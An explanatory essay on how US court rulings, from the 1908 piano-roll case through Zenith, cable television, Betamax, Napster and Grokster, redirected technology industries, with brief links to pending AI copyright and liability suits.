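# Court rulings that redirected technology industries, and what pending AI cases could do

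## How a court ruling reaches an industry

Lawsuits, mostly in the United States, have helped decide what companies can sell or whom they must pay in radio, cable television, home video, cloud storage, biotechnology, software and the web. In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable for what buyers of its Betamax video recorder taped at home. AI companies now face similar suits from copyright owners and from injured users and their families, and courts are also deciding how far the constitutional protection of speech covers AI.

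A lawsuit directly settles a dispute between its parties. Whether it affects the rest of an industry depends on which court ruled, at what stage of the case, and how insurers, investors, rivals and legislators interpret the result.

### Which courts bind which

The US federal courts have three levels. Trials take place in 94 district courts. Above them are 13 courts of appeals. Twelve of these each cover a region, called a circuit, and the thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears certain kinds of case from the whole country, especially patent cases. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service, appeal judges hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. They usually sit in panels of three and check whether the trial was fair and whether the trial court applied the right law. The Supreme Court chooses its cases from more than 7,000 requests a year. It tends to pick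 those that raise an unusually important principle or on which two appeal courts have disagreed, so in most disputes the appeal court's decision is final.

A precedent is an earlier ruling that lower courts in the same system must follow. According to *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide from Georgetown University's law school, a court must follow the higher courts that cover its territory. A Fourth Circuit ruling therefore binds a district judge in North Carolina, but a district judge in Ohio may consider it and does not have to follow it. A district court's ruling binds no other court, and the Supreme Court said in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that it does not bind even the same judge in a different case.

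Each of the fifty states has its own court system, whose highest court has the final say on that state's law. Copyright and patents are federal law, while the law of injuries is mostly state law. A Supreme Court decision on copyright therefore changes the rules nationwide, but a decision by California's highest court on injuries from a chatbot would not bind judges applying Texas law. In civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, judges start from a written code and are not formally bound by earlier rulings, though in practice they pay attention to their own high courts.

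### What each kind of ruling is worth

A suit opens with a complaint. The defendant can immediately ask the judge to dismiss it, for example by arguing that the law offers no remedy for what the complaint describes. A refusal means only that the plaintiff could win if the allegations are true, though headlines often report it as a defeat for the company. The case then moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Afterward, either side may ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, which the judge can grant when no fact that matters to the outcome is in dispute.

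Rulings before trial can change. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to build an AI search tool. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused summary judgment because the facts were in dispute. He then reconsidered, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, and in February 2025 gave Thomson Reuters a partial win on the same claims.

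Claims that survive these motions can go to a jury, which decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. Juries give no reasons, so a verdict sets no legal rule. It affects the rest of the industry through the size of the award, which may later be overturned. A Virginia jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers it knew were downloading music illegally. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that the evidence was legally insufficient, leaving the companies without the $1 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

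An appellate ruling affects later cases because lower courts in its jurisdiction must follow it. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross, and its ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use of copyrighted material. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) sharply criticises the result. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expected other litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

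Only 1.1 per cent of the civil cases that federal courts closed in fiscal 2014 reached trial, down from 4.3 per cent in 1990, according to U.S. Courts. Many of the rest settle, because settling saves both sides the cost of a trial. In an example from Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Law* (2000), both sides expect the plaintiff to win $100,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The plaintiff should then accept anything above $90,000 and the defendant should pay anything below $110,000, so any amount in between suits both. They go to trial mainly when the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. A settlement is a contract that binds only the parties, and they often keep its terms secret. A company that expects a hundred similar suits has a further reason to settle the strongest of them, because a settlement gives the other plaintiffs no precedent to cite.

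### From the ruling to the industry

A court can forbid a product with an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A holding that a product is lawful affects rivals without any order, because they can now build the product too. Ross was already defunct when the Third Circuit ruled, so any effect of the holding on the AI industry will come through companies that were not in the case.

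Damages attach a financial cost to conduct. US copyright owners can seek statutory damages without proving a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company that infringed 100,000 works would owe between $75 million and $3 billion, or as much as $15 billion for wilful infringement. The potential size of these awards gives defendants a strong reason to settle or buy licences, and the sums they pay become a guide for the next negotiation. Sometimes a legislature instead creates a compulsory licence, which lets others use protected works at a fixed or regulated price without the owner's consent.

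Investors and insurers respond to a company's odds of losing in court, often well before any company has lost. Economists have measured one such response, in venture investment after a ruling on the cable company Cablevision's remote video recorder. In Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), an insurer that can observe how careful its client is charges a premium equal to the expected harm, so the client has as much reason to take care as if it paid the victims itself. If the insurer cannot observe care, it typically sells only partial cover, and the client takes somewhat less care than it should. New technologies are probably closer to the second case, because insurers have few past claims from which to judge what counts as careful conduct.

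Discovery can change an industry even when the plaintiff loses. Evidence that the parties exchange in discovery is not part of the trial record, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, but lawyers attach some of it to their motions, and most filings in civil cases are public. Regulators, reporters and other plaintiffs can then read what a company's engineers wrote to each other. An early settlement prevents this disclosure.

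Finally, a ruling can lead Congress to pass a new law. After the Cox decision, the Congressional Research Service described what Congress could do if it disliked the result, including defining for itself what counts as contributing to someone else's infringement. Congress can pass a law to override a court's interpretation of a statute but not its interpretation of the Constitution, so rulings on free speech are much harder to undo than rulings on copyright.

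### When "redirected" is the right word

Industries often change after a famous case, but a ruling redirected an industry only if the industry would have developed differently without it. In injury law, a plaintiff must normally show that the injury "would not have occurred but for the defendant's breach", as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) puts it. Applying the same test to a ruling means asking whether the investment, product or statute that followed would have come anyway.

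It is hard to tell how much a ruling changed an industry, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the court had ruled the other way. Falling hardware costs or a new competitor may explain the same change. The effect of a ruling that permits a product is especially hard to see, because the product simply stays on sale; the proper comparison is with the ban that the court declined to impose. Investors also anticipate rulings, so part of the effect may appear months earlier. The best evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group affected by a ruling with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Few rulings can be studied this way. For most, the evidence is timing, company records and participants' accounts, so we can be less confident that the ruling caused the change.

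### What a plaintiff has to prove

In copyright, someone who copies or distributes a work without permission is directly liable. Secondary liability makes one party answer for another's infringement, and it has two forms. Vicarious liability falls on someone, such as the owner of a music venue, who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Contributory liability falls on someone who helps another to infringe, and since Cox it requires that the defendant induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. An AI company that copies works to train a model does the copying itself, so any liability for that copying would be direct. If a user prompts the model for a pirated story, the user may be the direct infringer, and any liability for the company would then be secondary.

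The usual defence to a direct claim is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *More Information on Fair Use*, explains the four factors that judges weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Noncommercial use helps the defendant, and so does transformative use, meaning copying for a purpose or character different from that of the original.
2. The nature of the work. Copying a technical article is easier to defend than copying a novel.
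3. The amount taken, in quality as well as quantity. Courts have sometimes excused the copying of a whole work, and sometimes condemned the copying of a small part that was its "heart".
4. The effect on the market for the original, including the harm that would follow if everyone did the same.

No formula combines them, which is one reason why companies find these cases so hard to predict.

Injury claims rest mainly on negligence or strict liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, and in the United States it applies to sellers of defective products. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* distinguishes manufacturing defects,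 where one unit departs from the specification; design defects, which affect the whole product line; and warning defects, where users are not told of a danger. Every copy of a piece of software is alike, so suits over software are more likely to concern design and warnings.

Judges have occasionally expressed the standard of care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is liable if B < P × L, where B is the burden of preventing an accident, P is its probability and L is the severity of the injury.

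### The safety incentive

The same arithmetic predicts what a company will do before any accident has happened. Shavell's simplest example is a $500 precaution that cuts the harm for which a party would have to pay from $3,000 to $2,000. The party spends $500 to save $1,000, so it takes the precaution. In real life, though, a company seldom expects to pay for all the harm it causes. A company that looks only at liability will take a precaution if

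cost of the precaution < share of the harm it must pay for × expected harm avoided.

The safety incentive is the net gain or loss the company expects from taking one more precaution against harm to others.

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 5 to 2 per cent. Expected harm falls by $30 million a year, from $50 million to $20 million, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. It pays for the company only if the company expects to bear more than two thirds of the harm.

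| Situation | Share of harm the company pays | Liability avoided per year | Safety incentive per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers in full | 100% | $30 million | +$10 million |
| Three victims in four recover | 75% | $22.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| One victim in two recovers | 50% | $15 million | −$5 million |
| A statute bars the suits | 0% | $0 | −$20 million |

A court ruling can change how much of the harm a company causes it has to pay for. If a ruling lets a class of victims sue and so raises the company's share from 50 to 75 per cent, a precaution that was not worth buying before can become worth buying at the same price. A ruling can also cut the share to zero, for instance by reading Section 230 broadly. That 1996 law keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' content.

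The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. If courts regard this precaution as part of reasonable care, skipping it exposes the company to the full $50 million of expected harm, and the precaution is worth its cost once the company expects to bear 40 per cent of that harm. This threshold is somewhat too low, because two in five of those accidents would have happened even with the precaution. A court able to tell which ones would not hold the company liable for them, and the threshold would return to two thirds.

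The opposite problem arises if no court considers the precaution, because taking it then does nothing to reduce a company's liability. Shavell makes this point about any conduct that is hard to write into a standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. An AI developer's spending on safety research seems to fit that description well. Negligence also leaves the remaining $20 million of expected harm with the victims, so a company that takes due care has no reason to scale back a risky activity. Strict liability gives it a reason, since the company pays for those accidents too.

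Even without a court, reputation gives companies some reason to make their products safer, because buyers pay less for a product they know is dangerous. This incentive fails when buyers cannot see the risk, and it does little to protect people who never bought the product.

Courts can make up for victims who never sue or cannot prove their case by raising the awards against defendants who lose. If half of all victims recover, doubling the damages restores the full incentive to take precautions. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up with $400 million in assets and no insurance can pay at most 40 per cent of a $1 billion harm, so under strict liability it would skip the $20 million precaution even if every victim won. The biggest companies are in the same position if the disaster is large enough. Shavell's list of responses to this "judgment-proof problem" includes minimum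 asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability, which are mostly matters for a legislature.

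## Radio and cable television: rulings that left a gap for Congress to fill

When a new technology appears that a statute did not anticipate, a court can stretch the old wording to cover it, or hold that the statute does not apply and leave the matter to the legislature. US courts held that existing statutes did not cover the player piano in 1908, Zenith's radio broadcasts in 1926, or cable television in 1968 and 1974. In each case, a business operated for a while without a rule until Congress wrote one.

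### Piano rolls and the first compulsory licence

A player piano sounds its notes when air passes through holes in a moving roll of paper. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls for them that year without owing composers anything. White-Smith, a music publisher, held the copyright in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". It sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and rolls of both songs.

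In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. Copyright gave the publisher the sole right to copy its music, so the Court had to decide whether a piano roll was a copy. Justice William Day adopted an expert witness's definition of a copy as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the testimony was that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music, and Day concluded that a roll was part of a machine. He added that if rolls were copies, so were the cylinders of music boxes, and Congress had surely not meant to ban those. Earlier judges in the United States and England had all decided the same way, and Congress had since amended the law without correcting them. Day accepted that the roll makers might be using composers' work without paying, but thought this was a matter for legislators. Justice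 Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred only because of the earlier decisions. He thought anything that mechanically reproduced the sounds should count as a copy, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow.

The reasoning also covered phonograph records. The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) told the trade that the ruling was very important to record makers.

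Congress responded with the Copyright Act of March 1909, which gave composers control over the first recording of a song. After that, any other company could record it for two cents per roll or disc, without the composer's consent. This was the first compulsory licence in US copyright law. Congress chose it over an exclusive right because the Aeolian Company, the leading maker of player pianos, had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers in the hope that the courts would rule in their favour. An exclusive right would have given Aeolian a large part of the popular repertoire.

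The ruling more plausibly affected the statute's terms than its existence, since bills to revise copyright had been before Congress since 1906 and publishers were already lobbying for rights over mechanical music. Because Apollo had won, the publishers had to ask Congress for something new, and they got a right to payment without the power to refuse use. Had White-Smith won, the roll makers would have had to ask Congress for a change, with Aeolian's contracts already in force. The price then stayed at two cents until 1978, while consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold, so the licence became steadily cheaper for record companies.

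### Zenith and the months without a regulator

The Radio Act of 1912, written in the age of ship telegraphy, required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce to transmit. When broadcasting grew rapidly in the early 1920s, the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, used his licensing power to regulate the industry. He assigned frequencies to stations, limited their power and made some of them share hours. By November 1925 the country had almost 600 stations on 96 channels, and another 175 applicants were waiting, according to the history of radio regulation in Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943).

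Hoover's legal authority for this was weak. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington held that he could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, though he could choose the wavelength and the hours. The Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer with a station outside Chicago, tested his remaining powers. Its licence allowed it to broadcast only on Thursdays from ten to midnight, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times and on a wavelength it had no permission to use, and the government prosecuted.

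Judge James Wilkerson ruled for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). He reasoned that Congress had written the regulations into the Act itself and had given the Secretary no express power to add to them. The Act did tell the Secretary to state each station's hours in its licence, but Wilkerson took this to refer to a narrow rule about sharing time with naval and military stations, and he reasoned that a court should not convict under an ambiguous criminal statute. He also saw a constitutional problem with letting the Secretary divide the evening between Zenith and General Electric, because Congress had set no standard for doing so and cannot hand over its power to make law. Lastly, Congress had set a $100 penalty for breaking its regulations, so prosecutors could not use the heavier penalty for operating without a licence, which was a fine of up to $500 and loss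 of the equipment.

Other courts were free to disagree with Wilkerson, and the 1923 decision supported the opposite view on wavelengths. Instead of appealing, Hoover asked the Justice Department for its opinion. On 8 July 1926 the Acting Attorney General, William Donovan, advised that the Secretary had no authority over any station's frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up regulating and urged the stations to regulate themselves. Donovan's opinion did more than Wilkerson's judgment to extend the Zenith result nationwide.

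By Frankfurter's account, almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and 23 February 1927. A magazine counted about 75 new stations by December 1926, and about as many existing stations that had changed wavelength. Much of the rush may have come from applicants who were already waiting in 1925. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) called the situation it inherited "almost hopelessly involved".

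Like the accidents in the examples above, the interference harmed others. A station that moved next to a popular rival gained listeners and did not have to compensate the rival for those it lost. Before July, moving had put the station's licence at risk. Afterwards, its safety incentive to stay put was negative, meaning that it did better by moving.

### Whether the courts were already solving it

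WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, sued a competitor that had moved close to its frequency in September 1926. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, an Illinois state judge, Francis Wilson, ordered the competitor to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. Wilson compared a wavelength to a trade name and to rights over a river, and reasoned that a business that had spent time and money establishing itself on a wavelength had a better claim than a later arrival. The trade magazine *Radio Broadcast*, in *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927), welcomed the ruling as establishing a legal right of priority, and other stations filed similar suits.

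Congress instead made stations waive any claim to own a wavelength, in a joint resolution that became law on 8 December 1926. The Radio Act followed on 23 February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence if that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". That phrase gave the government the standard that Wilkerson had looked for and not found.

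Economists have argued ever since about whether this was necessary. In a 1959 article on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio commission's successor, Ronald Coase argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. He reasoned that nearly everything people want is scarce. Land would be as chaotic as the airwaves if one person could park cars where another was growing wheat, but property rights prevent that. In his view, the government could have defined exclusive rights in frequencies, sold them, and left the rest to the market.

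Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, shares Coase's preference for property rights but rejects the idea that Congress made a mistake. Broadcasters were already buying and selling stations together with their wavelengths, and Commerce Department officials explained this trade to senators in early 1926. Hazlett argues that politicians understood property rights and wanted to prevent them, because a station that owned its frequency would owe the government nothing. The large stations wanted protection from newcomers. Hoover had been asking for legislation for years, and Hazlett believes he let the confusion continue in order to get it. Hoover did not appeal the ruling, and he refused to organise a voluntary truce that nearly all the broadcasters wanted.

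In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) read the same congressional record and found a different motive: fear that a few owners would control political speech. Senator James Couzens asked whether one buyer could take over a city's airwaves by purchasing its stations. Representative Luther Johnson pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, someone could start another, but nobody could start another radio station once the frequencies had run out. An auction does not help with that problem and may make it worse, because it lets the wealthiest bidders buy political influence, as a market in votes would.

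The evidence that Congress knew about property rights is strong, but the evidence that courts would have established those rights on their own is much weaker. *Oak Leaves* was a temporary order from one trial judge in one county, about two stations in the same city. Radio signals cross state lines, and judges in fifty jurisdictions might not have agreed on who came first. It is also doubtful that the case pushed Congress to act. Moss and Fein cite the economist Charlotte Twight, who objected that Congress had started towards a law months earlier. Hazlett also counts three earlier radio bills that passed one house and then died, so there was plainly support for legislation before *Zenith*. The *Zenith* ruling and the interference seem only to have made it more urgent.

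The established commercial stations benefited from the result. The new commission returned stations to their old assignments and declined to widen the broadcast band to make room for more. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. But a first-come, first-served rule would also have favoured the established stations. The statute's main effect on them was to let the government attach conditions to their licences.

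### NBC v. United States and the sale of a network

How far those conditions could go was not settled until 1943. The Communications Act of 1934 had kept the public-interest standard and created the FCC, which began to investigate the radio networks in 1938. It found that 341 of the 660 commercial stations belonged to a national network, and that NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 per cent of night-time transmitting power. Their contracts bound stations for five years and barred them from carrying other networks' programmes. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, had the exclusive rights to baseball's World Series. NBC and CBS held their affiliates to the contracts, so thousands of people in towns with no other station could not hear the games.

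The FCC licensed stations, so it regulated the networks through them. In 1941 it announced that it would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract broke its new rules. Affiliation could last two years at most, networks could claim only limited hours of a station's time, and stations had to be free to reject programmes.

NBC and CBS sued, arguing that Congress had meant the FCC only to direct traffic, keeping signals from interfering with each other. Frankfurter, writing for the majority, replied that the Act also gave it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". Because frequencies are limited, someone has to choose between applicants, and when two are equally sound technically, the choice has to rest on something else. He also rejected the networks' free-speech argument.

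The threat of regulation started the sale that created ABC, and the ruling, which is often credited with creating the network, probably hastened the sale by ending any hope that the courts would strip the FCC of its power. NBC ran two networks, the Red and the Blue, and one of the FCC's rules would have stopped stations from joining a company that did so. The FCC had suspended that rule indefinitely in October 1941, and the Court expressly declined to consider it. NBC's parent company, RCA, nevertheless split off the Blue network in early 1942 to prepare it for sale. In July 1943, less than three months after the judgment, RCA agreed to sell the Blue to Edward Noble, the owner of Life Savers sweets, for $8 million, and Noble's company became ABC.

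### Cable television: a performance or an antenna?

Cable television began in the late 1940s in towns where hills blocked the broadcast signal. An operator put up a tall antenna, ran wires to homes and charged a monthly fee, but paid nothing to the stations whose programmes it carried or the studios that had made them. Fortnightly ran two such systems in West Virginia, bringing in five stations from Pittsburgh, Steubenville and Wheeling. United Artists, which had licensed films to those stations but not to Fortnightly, sued for infringement of its exclusive right to perform the films in public. A federal trial court ruled for the studio in 1966, and an appeals court did the same in 1967.

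The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television* in June 1968. Justice Potter Stewart wrote, "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." A broadcaster selects programmes and sends them out, while a viewer supplies the equipment to receive them. Stewart placed cable with the viewers, because a cable system did only what a household could have done with a very good antenna and an amplifier. The government had proposed a compromise between studios and cable companies, but the Court left that to Congress. Justice Abe Fortas dissented, citing a 1931 case in which the Court had held that a hotel performed music when it piped radio broadcasts to its guests. He could not see why a cable company was different.

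The antenna comparison was harder to sustain six years later, when cable systems were using microwave links to import signals from cities hundreds of miles away, far beyond the reach of a household antenna. In *Teleprompter Corp. v. CBS* (1974), the Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court, which had treated this as performance. The Court reasoned that distance did not change what the cable system was doing, because the broadcaster had already released the programme to the public and the system merely brought it to more people. The Court also did not think that studios would necessarily lose money. Advertisers pay for audiences, so a station with extra cable viewers could charge more for advertising, and the studio could charge the station more for the film. This argument is weak because it assumes that advertisers in one city care about viewers in another, which a local car dealer,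 for example, does not.

Industry counts put cable at about 1.3 million subscribers at the start of 1965, 2.8 million in 1968, 8.7 million in 1974 and 16 million in 1980. Growth did not speed up after the *Fortnightly* ruling in 1968. Subscriptions grew by about 30 per cent a year in the three years before it, even though cable companies were losing in court for part of that time, and by about 21 per cent a year in the six years after it. The ruling did protect cable companies from an injunction or damages for past infringement, and subscriber numbers cannot show how many systems would have closed if the studios had won.

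The FCC was also holding cable back. From 1966, a cable system in any of the hundred largest television markets needed FCC approval, after a hearing, to import a distant station. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable one week before it decided *Fortnightly*. A virtual freeze in the big cities followed, until new rules in 1972 allowed a small number of distant stations. The FCC dropped those limits only in 1980. Hazlett describes the FCC's policy towards broadcasters' competitors, especially cable, as openly restrictive. So when the Court made programmes free to cable operators, the FCC was keeping operators from using those programmes where most people lived. No difference-in-differences study separates the effect of the ruling from that of the FCC's restrictions.

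Congress settled the copyright question in the Copyright Act of 1976. It redefined performance to include relaying a broadcast, a definition the Supreme Court later relied on when it ruled against the streaming start-up Aereo. Congress also gave cable companies a compulsory licence, so they did not have to negotiate with studios. Larger systems paid 0.675 per cent of their subscription revenue for the first distant station they carried and 0.425 per cent for each of the next three. A system with 20,000 subscribers at $7 a month would have paid about $18,500 of its $1.68 million annual revenue to carry two distant independent stations, or less than a dollar per subscriber.

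### How long the gaps lasted, and who gained

| Technology | Ruling | Statute | Interval | Who benefited in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls and records | February 1908 | March 1909 | 1 year | Makers of rolls and records, who paid no royalties |
| Radio | April 1926 | February 1927 | 10 months | New stations, and old ones that took better wavelengths |
| Cable television | June 1968 | October 1976 | 8 years 4 months | Cable operators, who paid nothing for programmes |

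How long each gap lasted seems to have depended on whom it hurt. Radio interference annoyed listeners, large broadcasters and set makers, and Congress closed the gap within a year. The cable gap hurt studios and broadcasters, but cable companies and their customers liked it, and the FCC's limits had already protected broadcasters in the big cities. The dispute over cable delayed the revision of the whole copyright statute for years. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only three cases, and in all three Congress was already discussing bills before the decisive ruling.

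After the interval, record makers and cable operators had a permanent right to keep doing what they had been doing, at a low price. Many of the new radio stations fared worse, because the commission put the older ones back where they had been. The most likely reason for the difference is that two stations on the same wavelength drown each other out, which royalties can't fix. Many companies can record the same song without interfering with each other, so Congress could let them all continue and make them pay.

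## Home video and file sharing: from Betamax to Cox

Piano-roll makers and cable operators used other people's work themselves, so the courts had to decide whether that use was illegal. Sony only sold a machine, the Betamax video recorder, and its customers did the copying at home. Film studios could hardly sue millions of viewers, so they sued Sony for contributory infringement. The Supreme Court ruled on that kind of liability again in 2005 and 2026, and its latest ruling affects whether AI companies are liable for infringing material that their users request.

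### Sony v. Universal

Sony brought the Betamax to the United States in 1975. Universal and Disney sued the next year in a federal court in Los Angeles, asking for damages and an order to stop sales. They argued that viewers infringed copyright whenever they taped a film from television, and that Sony was responsible because it supplied the means. The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in 1981.

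The Supreme Court nearly agreed with the Ninth Circuit, as Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. After the argument in January 1983, the justices voted five to four against Sony, and Justice Harry Blackmun began writing the majority opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had second thoughts and could not accept his draft. The justices had not agreed by June, so they heard the case again in October. O'Connor had changed sides by January 1984, when the Court ruled five to four for Sony in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens.

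The Copyright Act did not mention liability for other people's infringement, so Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company can sell an ordinary article of commerce even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent, because otherwise the patent owner could control trade in goods that have nothing to do with the invention. Stevens held that selling copying equipment is lawful if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Ochoa points out that Stevens worded this test in three ways in three consecutive sentences. The first asks whether people widely use the product for legitimate purposes, the second whether it is merely capable of substantial lawful uses, and the third whether those uses are commercially significant. A product that people could use lawfully but mostly don't would pass the second version and fail the first. The difference became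 important when file-sharing companies relied on the rule.

Stevens found two lawful uses for the Betamax. The first was taping programmes whose copyright owners did not mind. The four big sports leagues told the trial court that they had no objection, and so did Fred Rogers, the host of a children's programme, who liked the idea of parents recording the show to watch with their children later. The second was time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch at a more convenient time. Stevens held that time-shifting was fair use even without permission, partly because it was private and noncommercial. Viewers copied whole programmes, but broadcasters had already invited them to watch the whole programme for free. The studios had also failed to show that the practice was likely to reduce their income.

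Blackmun dissented, arguing that a viewer who tapes a programme creates nothing new, so the copying deserved less protection and the studios should have had to show only that it could harm a potential market. The majority did not decide whether viewers could build permanent libraries of tapes, and it invited Congress to take a fresh look at the technology.

### Whether the ruling saved home video

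The usual account is right that the studios made a fortune from the video recorder after trying to ban it. By the end of the 1980s, they were earning more from home video than from American cinemas. Its claim that the Betamax ruling saved the recorder by one vote is harder to defend.

According to Ochoa, American homes had about 800,000 recorders at the time of the trial, and about 10 million had been sold by January 1983, while the case was still pending. Sales continued to grow after the Ninth Circuit ruled against Sony.

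A defeat for Sony would probably not have taken the machines off the market either. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a court could award damages or a continuing royalty instead of a ban, because a ban would hurt the public. Soon after its ruling, members of Congress introduced bills to exempt home taping, and others proposed a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Millions of voters already owned a recorder, so some version of these bills would have had a good chance of passing. Congress had already given record makers and cable operators compulsory licences, and Germany had charged the makers of recording equipment a levy since 1965. In 1992, Congress adopted a similar scheme for digital audio recorders, with a royalty of 2 per cent on the machines and 3 per cent on blank media, and required circuits that blocked copies of copies. A 2 per cent royalty would have added about $12 to the price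 of a $600 video recorder.

The studios' income from cassettes also did not depend on the legality of taping, because it came from films they released themselves. Several studios were selling these before 1984. Rental shops relied on a separate rule that lets the owner of a lawful copy lend or rent it. A machine that only played tapes would have served both businesses.

The most likely alternative, then, was a slightly more expensive recorder, perhaps with copy controls. That is a guess about what Congress would have done, and no study measures it. The ruling probably had a larger effect on later products, because a company planning a new copying device could now ask whether it had a substantial lawful use, which is much easier than predicting what every customer would do with it.

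### Napster and the cost of knowing

Napster, a start-up founded in 1999, let people swap music files over the internet. Its software sent the names of the songs on each user's computer to a central index. When another user searched the index and clicked on a title, the file travelled directly between the two computers. Napster never stored the music. The record companies sued within months.

Napster argued that its service had lawful uses, as the Betamax did. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit agreed that it could not hold a company liable merely because people could use its system to infringe. But Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, while Napster kept running its service for users. The court held that Napster could be liable for contributory infringement if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that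 they were available on its system, and failed to act to stop them spreading. Napster could also be vicariously liable because it could search its index and bar users but did not do so adequately. The court ordered the trial judge to narrow an injunction against Napster, but the company could not comply even with the narrower version and shut down in July 2001.

Both kinds of liability depended on Napster's central index, which gave the company knowledge and control. Its successors therefore got rid of the central index. Grokster's software kept lists of files on some of its users' computers, and StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one computer to the next. Neither company could see or stop what people did with the software, so a court order against the company would not have stopped the copying. In this respect, the *Napster* ruling made infringement harder to police,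 because companies that were able to police it risked being held liable.

### Grokster and the cost of encouraging

The Ninth Circuit held that the Betamax rule protected Grokster and StreamCast because people could also use their software to share files lawfully. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the rule only stopped courts from inferring bad intent from a product's design. A company was liable for the resulting infringement if other evidence showed that it distributed a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright".

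The Court found three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, and neither had tried to develop a filter. Both also earned money from advertisements, so their revenue rose as people used the software more. The Court warned that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself. Grokster closed that November and agreed to a $50 million settlement.

The justices disagreed about whether the companies would have been liable if they had not promoted infringement, and the Court left the question open. The studios estimated that about 90 per cent of the available files were infringing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for three justices, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to justify a ruling for the companies before trial. Justice Stephen Breyer, also writing for three, replied that viewers had permission for only about 9 per cent of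 the taping in the Betamax case, and that lawful uses of file sharing would grow as it matured.

### Napster's investors and the music start-ups

In 2003, songwriters, music publishers and record labels also sued two companies that had funded Napster. The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad had invested $13 million in 2000 and installed one of its partners as chief executive, and the German media group Bertelsmann had lent Napster about $85 million. The plaintiffs argued that both companies had controlled Napster and kept it running while they knew about the infringement. The judge refused to dismiss the suits. Bertelsmann then settled with one group after another, paying $60 million to Universal Music in 2006, and $110 million to Warner Music and $130 million to music publishers in 2007. Hummer Winblad also settled, so no court made a final decision on whether an investor is liable in such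 a case.

These suits alarmed investors because a shareholder can normally lose no more than the amount invested. Suing investors was one answer to the judgment-proof problem, in which a start-up cannot pay for all the harm it does, because it added their assets to the start-up's. But it also gave investors a reason to avoid the whole field, including companies that never infringed anything.

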